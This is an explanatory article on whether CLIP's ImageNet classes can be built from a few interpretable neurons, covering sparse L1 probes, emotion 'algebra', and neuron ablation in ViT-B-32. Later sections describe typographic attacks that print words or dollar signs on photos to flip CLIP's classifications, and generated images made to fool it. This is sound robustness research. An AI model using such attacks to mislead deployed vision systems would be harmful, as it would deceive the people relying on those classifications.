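# How CLIP's ImageNet classes break down into a few interpretable neurons

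## CLIP, its neurons and the sparse linear probe

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI announced in January 2021. It converts pictures and sentences into lists of numbers of the same length, so that a program can measure how well a sentence fits a picture. Two months later, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) reported that single neurons in CLIP respond to one concept whether it appears as a photograph, a drawing or a written word. They called these multimodal neurons. They also reported that a very simple classifier can recognise many of the categories in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, by adding up the activity of about three neurons per category. Neural networks usually spread a computation over thousands of numbers that people can't interpret, so a classification based on three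 neurons that people can name would be unusually easy to understand.

### How CLIP matches pictures with text

CLIP has two halves. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns a sentence into another vector of the same length. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, who built CLIP, trained the two halves together on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet, as they describe in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). Training goes batch by batch. For a batch of N pairs the program computes the similarity of every image to every text, N × N numbers in all, then adjusts both encoders so that the N true pairs score higher and the mismatched ones lower. Hence "contrastive". The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

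$$\cos\theta=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here u is the image's vector, v is the text's vector and θ is the angle between them. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

CLIP's image encoder is trained only to help match each picture to its caption, without a list of the objects in the picture. People's captions mention celebrities, holidays, brands and moods as well as objects, which partly explains why CLIP has neurons for such things.

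### The image side of RN50x4

OpenAI trained CLIP models in several sizes. Goh and colleagues concentrated on a mid-sized one, RN50x4, whose image encoder is a scaled-up version of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network. A picture goes through it in this order:

1. The picture enters at 288 × 288 pixels and passes through a long series of convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters over the output of the layer before it and records how strongly each filter matches at each position. Most of these layers sit in four groups of 4, 6, 10 and 6 residual blocks (a residual block adds its result to its own input).
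2. The grid of positions shrinks by a factor of 32 on the way, so the final convolutional layer works on a 9 × 9 grid. This layer has 2,560 filters, each with its own 9 × 9 map of activations. Its last operation, the ReLU, replaces every negative value with zero.
3. An attention-pooling layer condenses the 81 positions into a single vector.
4. That vector has 640 numbers, and CLIP compares it with the text encoder's 640 numbers.

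The neurons here are the 2,560 channels of step 2. Feucht and Bau (2024) explain in *Neuron Interpretation* that, for convolutional networks, most authors use "neuron" to mean a whole filter and its map, while some use it for a single position in the map. Goh and colleagues follow the first usage, so the "dog neuron" is one filter that can fire anywhere in the picture.

Attention pooling matters because it decides how much each neuron counts. The clearest account comes from Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*. Treat each of the 81 positions as a vector z of 2,560 activations. The layer first averages the 81 vectors to make one extra vector, the class token, and adds to each of the 82 a learned marker of its position. Several attention heads then work in parallel. Each head h computes, from the picture itself, a set of weights a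 that sum to 1 and say how much each position should contribute. The output, which is the image's vector u, is

$$u=\sum_{h}\sum_{i} a_i^{h}\, z_i\, W^{h}$$

where the matrix W for each head stays the same for every picture. Each row of that matrix belongs to one neuron. So a neuron's effect on the final vector, through a given head, is a fixed push whose size depends on how active the neuron is and on where the head attends. The pushes from all the neurons simply add up. This is why it is not crazy to describe CLIP's output as a sum over neurons, although the attention weights themselves depend on the picture and spoil the simplicity somewhat.

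### ImageNet's 1,000 classes

ImageNet takes its categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups words with the same meaning into "synonym sets", or synsets, and arranges these in a hierarchy. For example, the synset for *chair* is a child of the synset for *furniture* (from the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, 2021). A Labrador retriever is a canine, which is a mammal, which is an animal. By August 2014, the full ImageNet collection held 14,197,122 images for 21,841 synsets (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014).

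By "ImageNet", researchers usually mean the much smaller set from that yearly competition. It has 1,000 classes, and *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026) lists 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Each photograph has one correct label. The organisers chose the 1,000 synsets so that none is an ancestor of another, which means the list can include many breeds of dog but not *dog* as well. In the first year they drew synsets at random and removed obscure ones by hand. In later years they replaced some, such as "New Zealand beach", which they dropped because nobody could draw a box around it. The resulting list is lopsided. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* counts 118 dog breeds and only three classes of person: groom, baseball player and scuba diver.

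CLIP's training used neither ImageNet's labels nor the WordNet hierarchy, which records, for example, that a Labrador is a kind of dog. However, Radford and colleagues gathered their 400 million image-text pairs by searching for a long list of terms, and they made sure the list included every WordNet synset. The names of ImageNet's classes were therefore among the search queries.

### Linear probes, dense and sparse

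A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers fit on top of a finished network. They freeze the network, run labelled images through it, record the activations, and fit one weight for every combination of neuron and class. The score of class c for image x is

$$s_c(x)=b_c+\sum_{n=1}^{2560} w_{c,n}\,a_n(x)$$

where a is the activation of neuron n, w is its weight for class c, and b is a constant for the class. (Each neuron has 81 activations, one per position, so something has to reduce them to one number first. Averaging is the simplest choice.) The class with the highest score wins. Because activations after the ReLU are never negative, the signs are easy to interpret: a positive weight makes the neuron's firing count as evidence for the class, and a negative weight makes it count against.

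With 1,000 classes and 2,560 neurons an ordinary probe has 2.56 million weights. It may classify well, but no one can read it. A sparse probe gets around this by making nearly all the weights exactly zero, and the standard tool is an L1 penalty. The fitting procedure then minimises

$$\text{classification error}+\lambda\sum_{c,n}|w_{c,n}|$$

so that every weight adds a cost in proportion to its size, and λ sets how heavy the cost is.

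A single weight w shows why the L1 penalty produces exact zeros. Suppose the error on the data is ½(w − m)², so the best value without a penalty is m. The L2 penalty, a common alternative, adds ½λw² and changes the best value to m/(1 + λ), which is closer to zero than m but never zero unless m is. The L1 penalty adds λ|w|, which moves the best value from m towards zero by λ, or to exactly zero if m is within λ of zero. With λ = 0.5, the L1 penalty shrinks a weight of 2 to 1.5 and a weight of 0.3 to zero, whereas the L2 penalty would shrink the second to 0.2. The slope of |w| stays the same as w approaches zero, but the slope of w² falls towards zero, so shrinking a small weight further reduces the L2 penalty less and less.

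Goh and colleagues credit the method behind their sparse linear model to Radford and colleagues. But the probes in the original CLIP paper used an L2 penalty, so the sparse version must differ at least in that respect. It uses three neurons per class on average, or roughly 3,000 non-zero weights out of 2.56 million.

The number of neurons kept, three, depends on λ, the strength of the L1 penalty. With a smaller λ, the probe would have kept more neurons and very likely classified better. When two neurons fire on much the same pictures, the penalty tends to keep one and set the other's weight to zero, so a weight of zero is poor evidence that a neuron is unrelated to the class.

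Feucht and Bau describe a blunter way to make a probe sparse, by letting it read from only k neurons at a time. Wes Gurnee and coauthors used these k-sparse probes on language models. With k = 1, training the probe amounts to searching for the one neuron that best predicts a feature.

### Zero-shot classification

CLIP can also classify pictures without a fitted probe, which is called zero-shot classification. A user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {class}", runs each sentence through the text encoder, and picks the class whose vector is most similar to the picture's vector. This was CLIP's main appeal because users can create new categories by typing them.

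Zero-shot classification is closer to a linear probe than it looks. If one ignores where things are in the picture, Goh and colleagues show, the similarity score takes the form

$$\frac{x_{\text{img}}^{T}\,W\,x_{\text{text}}}{\|x_{\text{img}}\|\,\|x_{\text{text}}\|}$$

where the first x is the vector of 2,560 neuron activations, the second is the text vector, and W is a fixed matrix. For any given sentence, W times the text vector is a list of 2,560 weights, one per neuron. In effect the text encoder writes a new linear probe for every sentence. Goh and colleagues concede that the approximation is "somewhat extreme", but they think it has the right structure.

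Zero-shot weights come from CLIP itself, and nothing pushes them towards zero. Researchers fit a probe's weights afterwards, using thousands of ImageNet photographs with labels that CLIP wasn't trained on. A sparse probe's weights also depend on the penalty. For RN50x4, Radford and colleagues measured 78.2% accuracy on ImageNet with a dense probe and 65.8% with zero-shot classification, so the labelled photographs do improve accuracy.

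### How a neuron gets its name

A reader can't interpret a weight on neuron 244 without knowing what the neuron responds to. Goh and colleagues looked at three kinds of evidence before choosing a label.

The simplest method is to run a large collection of pictures through the network and look at the ones that excite the neuron most, known as dataset examples. Anyone can do this for RN50x4. OpenAI published such pictures for every neuron through its online catalogue, Microscope, and the *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset* holds up to 100 top ImageNet pictures for each of the 2,560 neurons.

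Feature visualisation generates an image that activates a chosen neuron very strongly. The program starts from an arbitrary image and repeatedly changes its pixels in the direction that raises the neuron's activation. Feucht and Bau trace the idea to work by Dumitru Erhan in 2009. The method works less well for a neuron that responds to several different-looking things, because the program may draw them all on top of one another or draw only one. Goh and colleagues therefore developed a "faceted" version. They collect pictures on a theme, such as faces or logos, train a small probe on the network's lower layers to distinguish those pictures from ordinary ones, and use the probe to steer the optimisation towards that theme.

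For the last kind of evidence, they drew English words as images and recorded which ones activated the neuron most. The image encoder processes these words as shapes on a background, without using the text encoder. A neuron that "responds to text" is therefore responding to writing in a picture, which is also why a handwritten note can mislead the model.

Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the original "Spider-Man" neuron, number 244 in RN50x4, while looking through dataset examples. It responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costume, comic-book drawings, spider-themed icons and the written word "spider". Goh and colleagues contrast it with a neuron from an older network, Inception v1, that responds to photographs of faces but not appreciably to drawings of faces or to text. They liken neuron 244 to a neuron in the human brain that Quiroga and colleagues reported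 in 2005 from electrode recordings. That neuron fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. Sheridan Feucht finds the analogy a little odd, since CLIP's training forces it to link pictures with the meanings of captions. She also notes that Gabriel Kreiman, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, now doubts that line of work.

A label like "Spider-Man" is shorthand, since the neuron also responds to the heroes and villains of the Spider-Man comics. Similarly, a Barack Obama neuron also fires for Michelle Obama, though more weakly. Goh and colleagues think of these neurons as something like topics. All three methods focus on the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, so separate tests are needed to tell whether a label also fits the neuron's more common, weaker activity.

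### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. In Inception v1, for example, one neuron responds to both cars and cat heads. Goh and colleagues also found polysemantic neurons in CLIP, where the concepts often seem to be linked by similar wording. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

Some concepts have no neuron of their own. OpenAI's staff noticed that CLIP could often identify their own photographs as taken in San Francisco, but they found no San Francisco neuron, and the concept did not split neatly into parts such as "California" and "city". They suspected that CLIP encoded this information as a direction, a pattern of activity across many neurons.

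The superposition hypothesis would explain both observations. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. For example, two neurons can represent three features if feature A excites the first neuron, feature B excites the second, and feature C excites both. Each neuron is then polysemantic, but later layers can still tell the features apart as long as A and B rarely occur together, because that combination looks like C. A layer of 2,560 neurons allows a great many such overlaps. To the extent that CLIP works this way, a weight on one neuron is a weight on several features, and the neuron's label may name only the most conspicuous of them.

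### The claim

Goh and colleagues claim that most neurons in the final convolutional layer of RN50x4 respond to something a person can recognise and name, and that ImageNet classes can be built from a few of these neurons. Their sparse probe recognises many of the 1,000 classes using about three neurons for each. The selected neurons make sense for the class; for example, a finance neuron helps identify a piggy bank. They also claim that the selected neurons form a rough hierarchy like WordNet's, with neurons for birds or dogs that serve many classes. OpenAI's announcement goes further and presents the probe's weights as insight into how CLIP itself classifies images.

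## What the classifier weights show

With about three neurons per class, the sparse probe reaches a top-5 accuracy of 56.4%, the share of pictures for which the right class is among its five highest scores. Goh and colleagues admit that this is poor by modern standards. It is still surprising that the probe works at all with only about 3,000 weights, roughly 1/850 as many as a dense probe has. Five random guesses among the 1,000 classes would succeed 0.5% of the time.

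A layer of 2,560 neurons contains about 2.8 billion different sets of three, so in principle every class could have its own set. Classes that resemble each other are harder to separate. If two dog breeds both get most of their score from a dog neuron, only their one or two remaining weights can distinguish them, and ImageNet has many breeds. Top-5 accuracy is lenient about this confusion, because it counts a husky image as correct as long as no more than four other classes score higher than husky.

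The gap between the two probes is larger than it looks, because the dense probe's 78.2% counts only first choices while the sparse probe's 56.4% counts any correct answer in its top five. For at least 21.8% of pictures (78.2 minus 56.4), the dense probe's first choice is right, but the sparse probe's few neurons aren't enough to put the right class even in its top five.

### Classes that share a neuron

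The weights are few enough for a person to read them all and see which classes share a neuron. Goh and colleagues found a bird neuron that counts as evidence for bald eagle, kite, magpie, albatross, dunlin, oystercatcher, American robin, jay and stork. A string-instrument neuron supports acoustic guitar, electric guitar, violin, cello, banjo and plectrum. A dog neuron supports Siberian husky, miniature pinscher, papillon, cocker spaniel and border collie.

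A bird neuron has a nonzero weight in many bird classes because it separates each of them from the hundreds of classes that aren't birds. The L1 penalty doesn't force this sharing, since it penalizes each weight separately, whether or not another class uses the same neuron.

The groups match WordNet only roughly. A plectrum is a tool for plucking strings, so a hierarchy of kinds wouldn't list it among the instruments, but people often photograph and mention plectrums with guitars. Goh and colleagues also found an underwater neuron that supports a cluster of water-related classes. WordNet has no such branch because it classifies a great white shark as a fish and a scuba diver as a person, even though they appear in similar pictures. These groupings fit the idea that the neurons represent something like topics.

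Goh and colleagues speculate that such hierarchies may appear in any learning system, since CLIP developed one without training on ImageNet. That seems too strong, because CLIP learned from captions, which often contain words like "bird" and "dog", and the search terms used to collect its training data included every WordNet synset. The evidence for the hierarchy is also only a handful of examples, with no score for how well the groups match WordNet and no comparison with another network.

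Goh and colleagues describe CLIP neurons for the whole world, the Northern Hemisphere, the United States and the US West Coast. The United States neuron generally doesn't fire when a more specific neuron, such as the West Coast one, does, so it seems to cover mainly the American things that no narrower neuron covers. In WordNet, by contrast, a broad category includes everything in its narrower ones, so every Labrador is also a dog.

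### The piggy bank as a sum

The best-known example, the piggy bank, comes from OpenAI's announcement rather than the journal article's discussion of ImageNet. According to the news site Gizmodo's report on the announcement, the two neurons that combine to identify a piggy bank are "finance" and "dolls, toys".

Suppose the finance neuron has a weight of 2, the toy neuron has a weight of 1 and the constant is zero. These weights, and the activations in the table, are invented to show how the sum works.

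$$s_{\text{piggy bank}} = 2\,a_{\text{finance}} + 1\,a_{\text{toys}}$$

| Picture | Finance activation | Toy activation | Piggy bank score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piggy bank | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Teddy bear | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Heap of banknotes | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Poodle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The banknotes score as high as the piggy bank because the probe adds up evidence of toys and evidence of money, and enough of one makes up for a complete lack of the other. OpenAI describes the neurons as "composing", but the classifier doesn't require an image to show something that is both a toy and to do with money.

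The probe's weighted sum cannot require two neurons to be active together, because ReLU activations have no upper limit and a high value in one neuron can make up for a zero in the other. If each neuron could only be 0 or 1 and both had a weight of 1, a threshold of 1.5 would require both. The probe also has no threshold and simply chooses the highest-scoring class. In the example, the banknotes are labeled "piggy bank" unless another class, such as wallet, scores more than 6. Goh and colleagues exploited this weakness by writing dollar signs over a picture of a dog.

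Another reason not to take "piggy bank = finance + toys" too literally is that the finance neuron, number 1330, already responds to pictures of piggy banks, according to OpenAI. The journal article introduces what is apparently the same neuron as one that responds to piggy banks, the written words "price" and "cheap", and the dollar sign. The probe may therefore be using a neuron that detects piggy banks, among other things, and adding a second neuron to help rule out the other things. The weights would look much the same if the probe were instead combining separate concepts of money and toys.

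### Sums from CLIP's text encoder

The probe's weights come from fitting ImageNet labels, so they are indirect evidence of how CLIP matches a picture with a sentence. For more direct evidence, Goh and colleagues examined the weights that the text encoder produces in zero-shot classification. They used an approximation, derived from the formula for the attention-pooling layer, that ignores where things are in the picture.

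Let x with a subscript i be the neurons' activations at position i, and let A be the attention weights, which sum to 1. Leaving out constants and treating the layer as if it had a single head, its output is

$$y = W_o W_v \sum_i A_i x_i$$

Suppose that every position has the same activations x, as if the picture were plain wallpaper. The sum is then x whatever the attention weights are, and the similarity between the picture and a text vector t, before dividing by the vectors' lengths, becomes

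$$y\cdot t = x^{T}\,(W_o W_v)^{T}\,t$$

This is called bilinear because it is linear in x when t is fixed and linear in t when x is fixed. The matrix in the middle is the fixed W from the zero-shot formula. In a real picture, a piggy bank might occupy only ten of the 81 positions, and its effect on the result depends on whether the heads attend to those ten.

Goh and colleagues used the approximation to ask how CLIP represents emotions, since English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons. They proceeded as follows:

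1. They took a list of emotion words from a "feeling wheel", a chart that psychologists use, and put each word into three sentences, such as "i am feeling {emotion}".
2. For each sentence they calculated the 2,560 neuron weights.
3. They fitted a sparse classifier to these lists of weights, to find the few neurons that best distinguish one emotion word from the others.
4. They removed by hand any neurons that respond to bigrams (pairs of adjacent letters or words).

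The results can be written as equations. "Jealous" is success + grumpy, "bored" is relaxed + grumpy, and "surprised" is celebration + shock. "Interested" is question mark + heart, while "inquisitive" is question mark + shocked. Some of the neurons represent objects, such as the lightning neuron that contributes to "powerful" and the painting neuron that contributes to "creative". Other combinations reflect stereotypes, such as an overweight neuron in "confident" and an Asian culture neuron in "pressured". "Intimate" is soft smile + heart − sick, which Goh and colleagues object to because subtracting sick excludes intimate moments with a loved one who is ill.

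OpenAI presents sums like these as a "simple algebra" of concepts, but how to interpret them depends heavily on steps 3 and 4. The classifier in step 3 relies on neurons that distinguish "jealous" from the other words on the list. A neuron that contributes heavily to every emotion word, such as one for faces, would not appear in the sum. So "success + grumpy" describes what distinguishes "jealous" within this list, which isn't the same as what makes CLIP match a picture to the word. With three sentences per emotion and 2,560 neurons to choose from, several different small sets of neurons could probably separate the words about equally well.

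Cleaning the equations by hand also makes them tidier. CLIP can read, so it can match a picture to "jealous" by recognising part of the written word, and neurons that respond to bigrams presumably help with that. Goh and colleagues had an understandable reason to leave these neurons out of a discussion of emotions, but the published equations therefore omit some of what the method found.

The researchers checked the approximation by taking the neuron with the largest weight in each equation and artificially raising its activation while CLIP processed a blank image. Each time, the score for the emotion word went up. This is good evidence that the largest term pushes in the right direction, but the smaller terms and the minus signs remain untested. The approximation should also be at its best on a blank image, because the image has almost no content.

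A second analysis depends less on individual neurons. Goh and colleagues took the weight lists for all the emotion words and used non-negative matrix factorisation, which rewrites each list as a sum of a few shared patterns, without any subtraction. With two patterns, they roughly recovered pleasantness and arousal, the two axes psychologists often use for mood. With seven, they came close to a standard set of basic emotions, except that a group of affection words, including "loving" and "lonely", replaced disgust. The weight lists as a whole therefore contain sensible structure, but this is a weaker claim than saying that each emotion is a sum of two or three neurons.

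### San Francisco

OpenAI's own counterexample is San Francisco. CLIP had no neuron for the city but could often recognise it, and could sometimes identify the neighbourhood, such as Twin Peaks. OpenAI's researchers used attribution, the kind of calculation behind the emotion equations, to look for a sum such as "California + city", but didn't find a neat one.

CLIP seems to have had suitable neurons for representing San Francisco. Goh and colleagues estimate that about 4% of neurons in RN50x4 respond mainly to geographic regions, which would be around 100 neurons, and they mention a West Coast neuron among the CLIP models they studied. Under the bilinear approximation, every sentence produces 2,560 neuron weights, so San Francisco must also be some weighted sum of neurons. However, a few large weights on neurons with sensible names did not account for most of that sum, as had been hoped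 they would.

Goh and colleagues say that the vast majority of the famous people CLIP recognises have no neuron of their own, and that CLIP represents them with combinations of neurons that are often related in meaning. For instance, the Donald Trump neuron also fires for his vice president, Mike Pence, and helps to represent Pence.

San Francisco and the piggy bank are single examples, so they don't show how common such failures are. Goh and colleagues don't report for how many of the 1,000 classes the selected neurons make sense to a person, and that count would be more informative than any further example.

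### Would another probe choose the same neurons?

When several neurons fire on the same pictures, which ones the sparse probe uses is partly arbitrary. The probe is also a new classifier, and it may not work the same way as a dense probe or CLIP's own matching. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) measured how much difference this makes in another network, a standard ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

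The last layer of that network is already a linear classifier, with 2,048 inputs (the authors call them deep features) for each class. Wong and colleagues kept the rest of the network and replaced this layer with a sparse one. They used the elastic net, which mixes the L1 and L2 penalties:

$$\lambda\left[(1-\alpha)\tfrac{1}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2+\alpha\|\beta\|_1\right]$$

Here β is the list of weights and α sets the mix of L1 and L2 penalties. The L1 part sets some weights to zero. The L2 part penalizes one large weight more than two half-sized ones, so correlated features tend to share the weight and the choice between them is less arbitrary. The selected classifier was the sparsest whose accuracy was within 5% of the best, in a series that ran from no features to fully dense.

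It needed only 20 to 30 features per class and lost little accuracy. Then they tested how much of each layer's performance comes from the ten features with the largest weights for each class:

| Features used | Dense layer | Sparse layer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 74.0% | 72.2% |
| Only the top ten | 58.5% | 69.8% |
| All except the top ten | 55.2% | 10.8% |

The sparse layer relies almost entirely on its top ten features. The dense layer is about as accurate with its top ten removed as with only those ten, so a list of its largest weights would explain it poorly. The two layers use the same features and have nearly the same accuracy, but they distribute their reliance on those features very differently. Likewise, a sparse probe on CLIP could be easy to interpret but offer little insight into a dense probe on the same neurons.

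The result is less clear-cut for a version of ResNet-50 trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input. The sparse layer's accuracy fell from 60.0% with all its features to 45.8% with only its top ten, so even a sparse layer can depend on more features than a person would want to examine.

Sparse layers help people understand a classifier. Wong and colleagues showed paid annotators five randomly chosen features that a sparse or dense layer uses for some class, with their weights but without the class name. The annotators then saw three pictures and guessed which one the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the dense one, compared with 33% by chance. The experiment shows that they could better predict the sparse classifier's behaviour, but not that they understood the original network any better.

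Three neurons per class is also far sparser than anything Wong and colleagues recommend. Their sparse layer ranks the right class first for 72% of pictures, whereas the CLIP probe ranks it in the top five for 56%. The comparison is loose because the networks and penalties differ, but I expect a CLIP probe that keeps most of its accuracy to need many more than three neurons for a typical class.

Later sparse classifiers mostly use concept scores as inputs instead of neurons. *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models* (2023) starts from CLIP's similarity between a picture and a set of concepts, selects a few concepts for each picture, and matches or improves on the accuracy of the classifiers it is compared with. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024) rewrites CLIP's image vector as a sum of a few concepts from a fixed list, with no negative weights and no extra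 training. *VLG-CBM* (2024) trains a layer to detect named concepts and then fits an elastic net on top, using Wong and colleagues' software. Because the inputs are named from the start, there is no need to interpret a neuron such as 1330, but these classifiers can't show whether CLIP's individual neurons represent those concepts.

*Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024), one of these projects, reports that sparse weights made the classifier rely too heavily on a single concept, much as in the piggy bank example. To fix this, the method switches off concepts at random during training, so the classifier has to draw on more of them.

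### Warnings from language models

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) examines what sparse probes can establish by using them to look for more than 100 features, such as whether a text is in French, in seven language models.

A probe that uses a few neurons can predict a feature well even when one neuron predicts it badly, and this can happen for different reasons. The feature might be a union, such as "is an athlete" with one neuron for each sport. It might be an intersection, such as "living female soccer player" with one neuron each for being alive, being female and playing soccer. Or it might be in superposition, spread over neurons that each respond to many unrelated things.

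Their example of superposition uses three neurons. Each fires on the phrase "social security" and on many unrelated phrases, which differ for each neuron. The sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they tested. So a good three-neuron sum is not by itself evidence that a concept has three meaningful parts. Superposition is a less likely explanation for CLIP's bird and dog classes, because someone who knew only a neuron's label could guess which classes it supports. It remains possible for classes whose neurons Goh and colleagues don't discuss.

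Gurnee and colleagues also warn that the sparsest probe can miss important neurons when others carry the same information. They recommend repeatedly removing the selected neurons and refitting the probe to find the rest. For CLIP, this would mean removing neuron 1330, the finance neuron, from the probe's inputs and checking which neurons replace it in the "piggy bank" class. If accuracy barely changed, the finance neuron would be one of several that the probe could use to identify the class.

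A neuron that predicts a feature very well may still have little effect on the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that fire almost only on French text and fixed them at zero, one at a time. This increased prediction error on French by an average of 8% in the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, and 0.2% in the largest, which has about 524,000.

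## What happens when the image or the neurons are changed

The sparse probe gives the finance neuron a positive weight for "piggy bank". If that weight reflects how CLIP works, anything that activates the neuron should make CLIP more likely to label a picture "piggy bank", even a picture of a dog. Goh and colleagues tested such predictions by writing on photographs, which they call a typographic attack.

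### Writing on the picture

Researchers first stuck misleading handwritten labels on everyday objects, such as an apple, and found that the labels often changed the classification. To measure how often this works, they used a program to print the same text at eight fixed positions, in one font, on each of 1,000 photographs from ImageNet's validation set. An attack succeeded if the classifier's first choice changed from another class to the target class.

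| Text | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Goh and colleagues put the success rate of their best attacks at 97%, slightly above the highest figure here.

They found "trash", "meow" and the dollar signs by looking for CLIP neurons that seemed sensitive to particular text. The neuron behind "trash", for instance, responds to waste containers, necklaces, and the written words "trash", "waste" and "garbage". They found "shark", "rifle", "pizza", "radio", "iPod" and "library" by a brute-force search through ImageNet's class names for short ones that work as attacks by themselves. Printing "pizza" eight times over an image of a chihuahua cut the score for Chihuahua from 17.5% to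 1.5% and raised the score for pizza to 83.7%.

The class-name attacks provide little evidence about the neurons. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and a picture with the word "pizza" in it probably has a caption about pizza, so one could predict that these attacks would work without looking at a neuron. "Trash" is nearly a class name too. The dollar signs are a better test because they don't name a piggy bank. Their success rate is the lowest of the four, but 36.4% is still high with 1,000 possible classes. It would help to know how the other 63.6% of pictures were classified, especially whether many moved to other money-related classes such as wallet. A comparison with meaningless symbols, such as three ampersands, would also help.

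The attacks targeted a more accurate classifier than the three-neuron probe. Before the program added any text, that classifier's first choice was right for 74.2% of the pictures, far more than the sparse probe gets right even with five guesses. So the link between money and piggy banks wasn't created by the L1 penalty, which forces the sparse probe to rely on a few neurons. Chelsea Voss, who ran these experiments, also confirmed that the attacks work on CLIP's zero-shot classifier, which has no fitted weights.

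OpenAI describes the dollar-sign attack as "forcing the finance neuron to fire", which is more than the experiment shows. Printing text over a photograph can change the activity of any of the 2,560 neurons. Neurons for shops, prices or writing in general may respond to the dollar signs, and a dog neuron may respond less because the text covers part of the dog. To isolate the effect of the finance neuron, neuron 1330, one could add the dollar signs but hold that neuron at its value on the clean picture. If the attack then failed, that would show that it depends on this neuron. One could also raise only neuron 1330 on the unaltered dog picture. Goh and colleagues report neither experiment for the piggy bank.

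The blank-image check on the emotion sums changed only one neuron. But it can't show that CLIP needs that neuron to match a real photograph with "jealous", because other neurons might supply the same evidence. Researchers have to remove neurons to test whether CLIP needs them.

### Removing neurons from a vision transformer

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, did this with ViT-B-32, a CLIP model whose image encoder is a vision transformer instead of a ResNet. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a vector. It adds one more vector, the class token, which eventually becomes the output. ViT-B-32 has 12 layers, each containing attention heads, which move information between these vectors, followed by a block of neurons that processes each vector separately.

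These neurons sit in the middle of the network, so a neuron can affect the output by several routes. Its direct contribution to the output is negligible. Gandelsman and colleagues concentrate on the route that runs from the neuron through the attention heads of later layers and then straight to the output:

$$\phi_n=\sum_{h}\sum_{i} p_i\,a_i^{h}\,\left(P\,W^{h}\,w_n\right)$$

Here p is the neuron's activation on patch i, and a is head h's attention to that patch. The bracketed part is a fixed vector for each neuron-head pair. The sum is nearly the same as the one for attention pooling in RN50x4, except that it runs over the heads of several layers.

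They used mean ablation, which replaces a component's contribution with its average over many images and so removes its information about the particular picture. They applied it to all the neurons of layer 9 in two ways. When they replaced the neurons' activations and let the later layers process the altered values, CLIP still classified 52.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly. When they replaced only the neurons' contributions through later attention heads, accuracy dropped to 29.6%.

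Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair, meaning that later parts of the network make up for what is missing. They add that CLIP stores much of its information redundantly, with many neurons for the same concept. So a neuron may have been contributing even if deleting it hardly changes accuracy. Self-repair may also partly explain why switching off single French-text neurons did so little harm to the largest language model Gurnee and colleagues tested.

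This should be less of a problem for the neurons in RN50x4's final convolutional layer, since no later neurons can compensate for them. But the pooling heads can still shift their attention, and redundancy can still make the results misleading. If three neurons respond to coins, removing one may have little effect because the other two remain.

Gandelsman and colleagues conclude that each neuron in ViT-B-32 has a significant effect on less than 2% of images. When they kept each neuron's contribution on the images where it was large and replaced it with its average on all the others, accuracy barely changed. When they replaced it only on the 100 images where it was largest, accuracy fell significantly.

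Even if each neuron matters for only 2% of ImageNet pictures, a class may need more than a few neurons. Two percent is as many pictures as 20 classes contain, which would suit a neuron for, say, one group of birds. But each layer of ViT-B-32 has 3,072 neurons, so an average picture would involve about 60 of them in a single layer.

The neurons also mix concepts. For each neuron, Gandelsman and colleagues found the direction in which it pushes the output, then approximated that direction as a weighted sum of CLIP's vectors for words or phrases. The leading terms for neuron 2914 include "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet", and the images it affects most show both boats and cars. When they used full image descriptions instead of single words, the neuron's leading terms included a stretch limousine and the neck folds of a Bullmastiff. They needed 128 texts per neuron to get close to CLIP's original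 accuracy, so a label of a few words leaves out much of what a neuron contributes.

Gandelsman and colleagues used these mixtures to predict mistakes. Suppose the aim is a picture of a dog that CLIP takes for a deer:

1. They selected the 100 neurons from layers 8 to 10 that do most to separate "dog" from "deer".
2. From the texts that describe those neurons, they took the 25 words most associated with the wrong answer.
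3. A language model wrote image descriptions that combined some of these words with a dog and left out anything to do with deer.
4. An image generator made 100 pictures from ten of the descriptions, and the researchers removed by hand any that showed the wrong animal or lacked the right one.

They ran each experiment three times and compared it with the same procedure using 100 random neurons. They also compared it with a method that skips the neurons and takes the words whose CLIP vectors best match the difference between the two classes. The table gives the average number of pictures out of 100 that fooled CLIP.

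| True class → mistaken class | Selected neurons | Random neurons | Similar words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 22.7 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 | 0.3 | 5.0 |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Horse → automobile | 5.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

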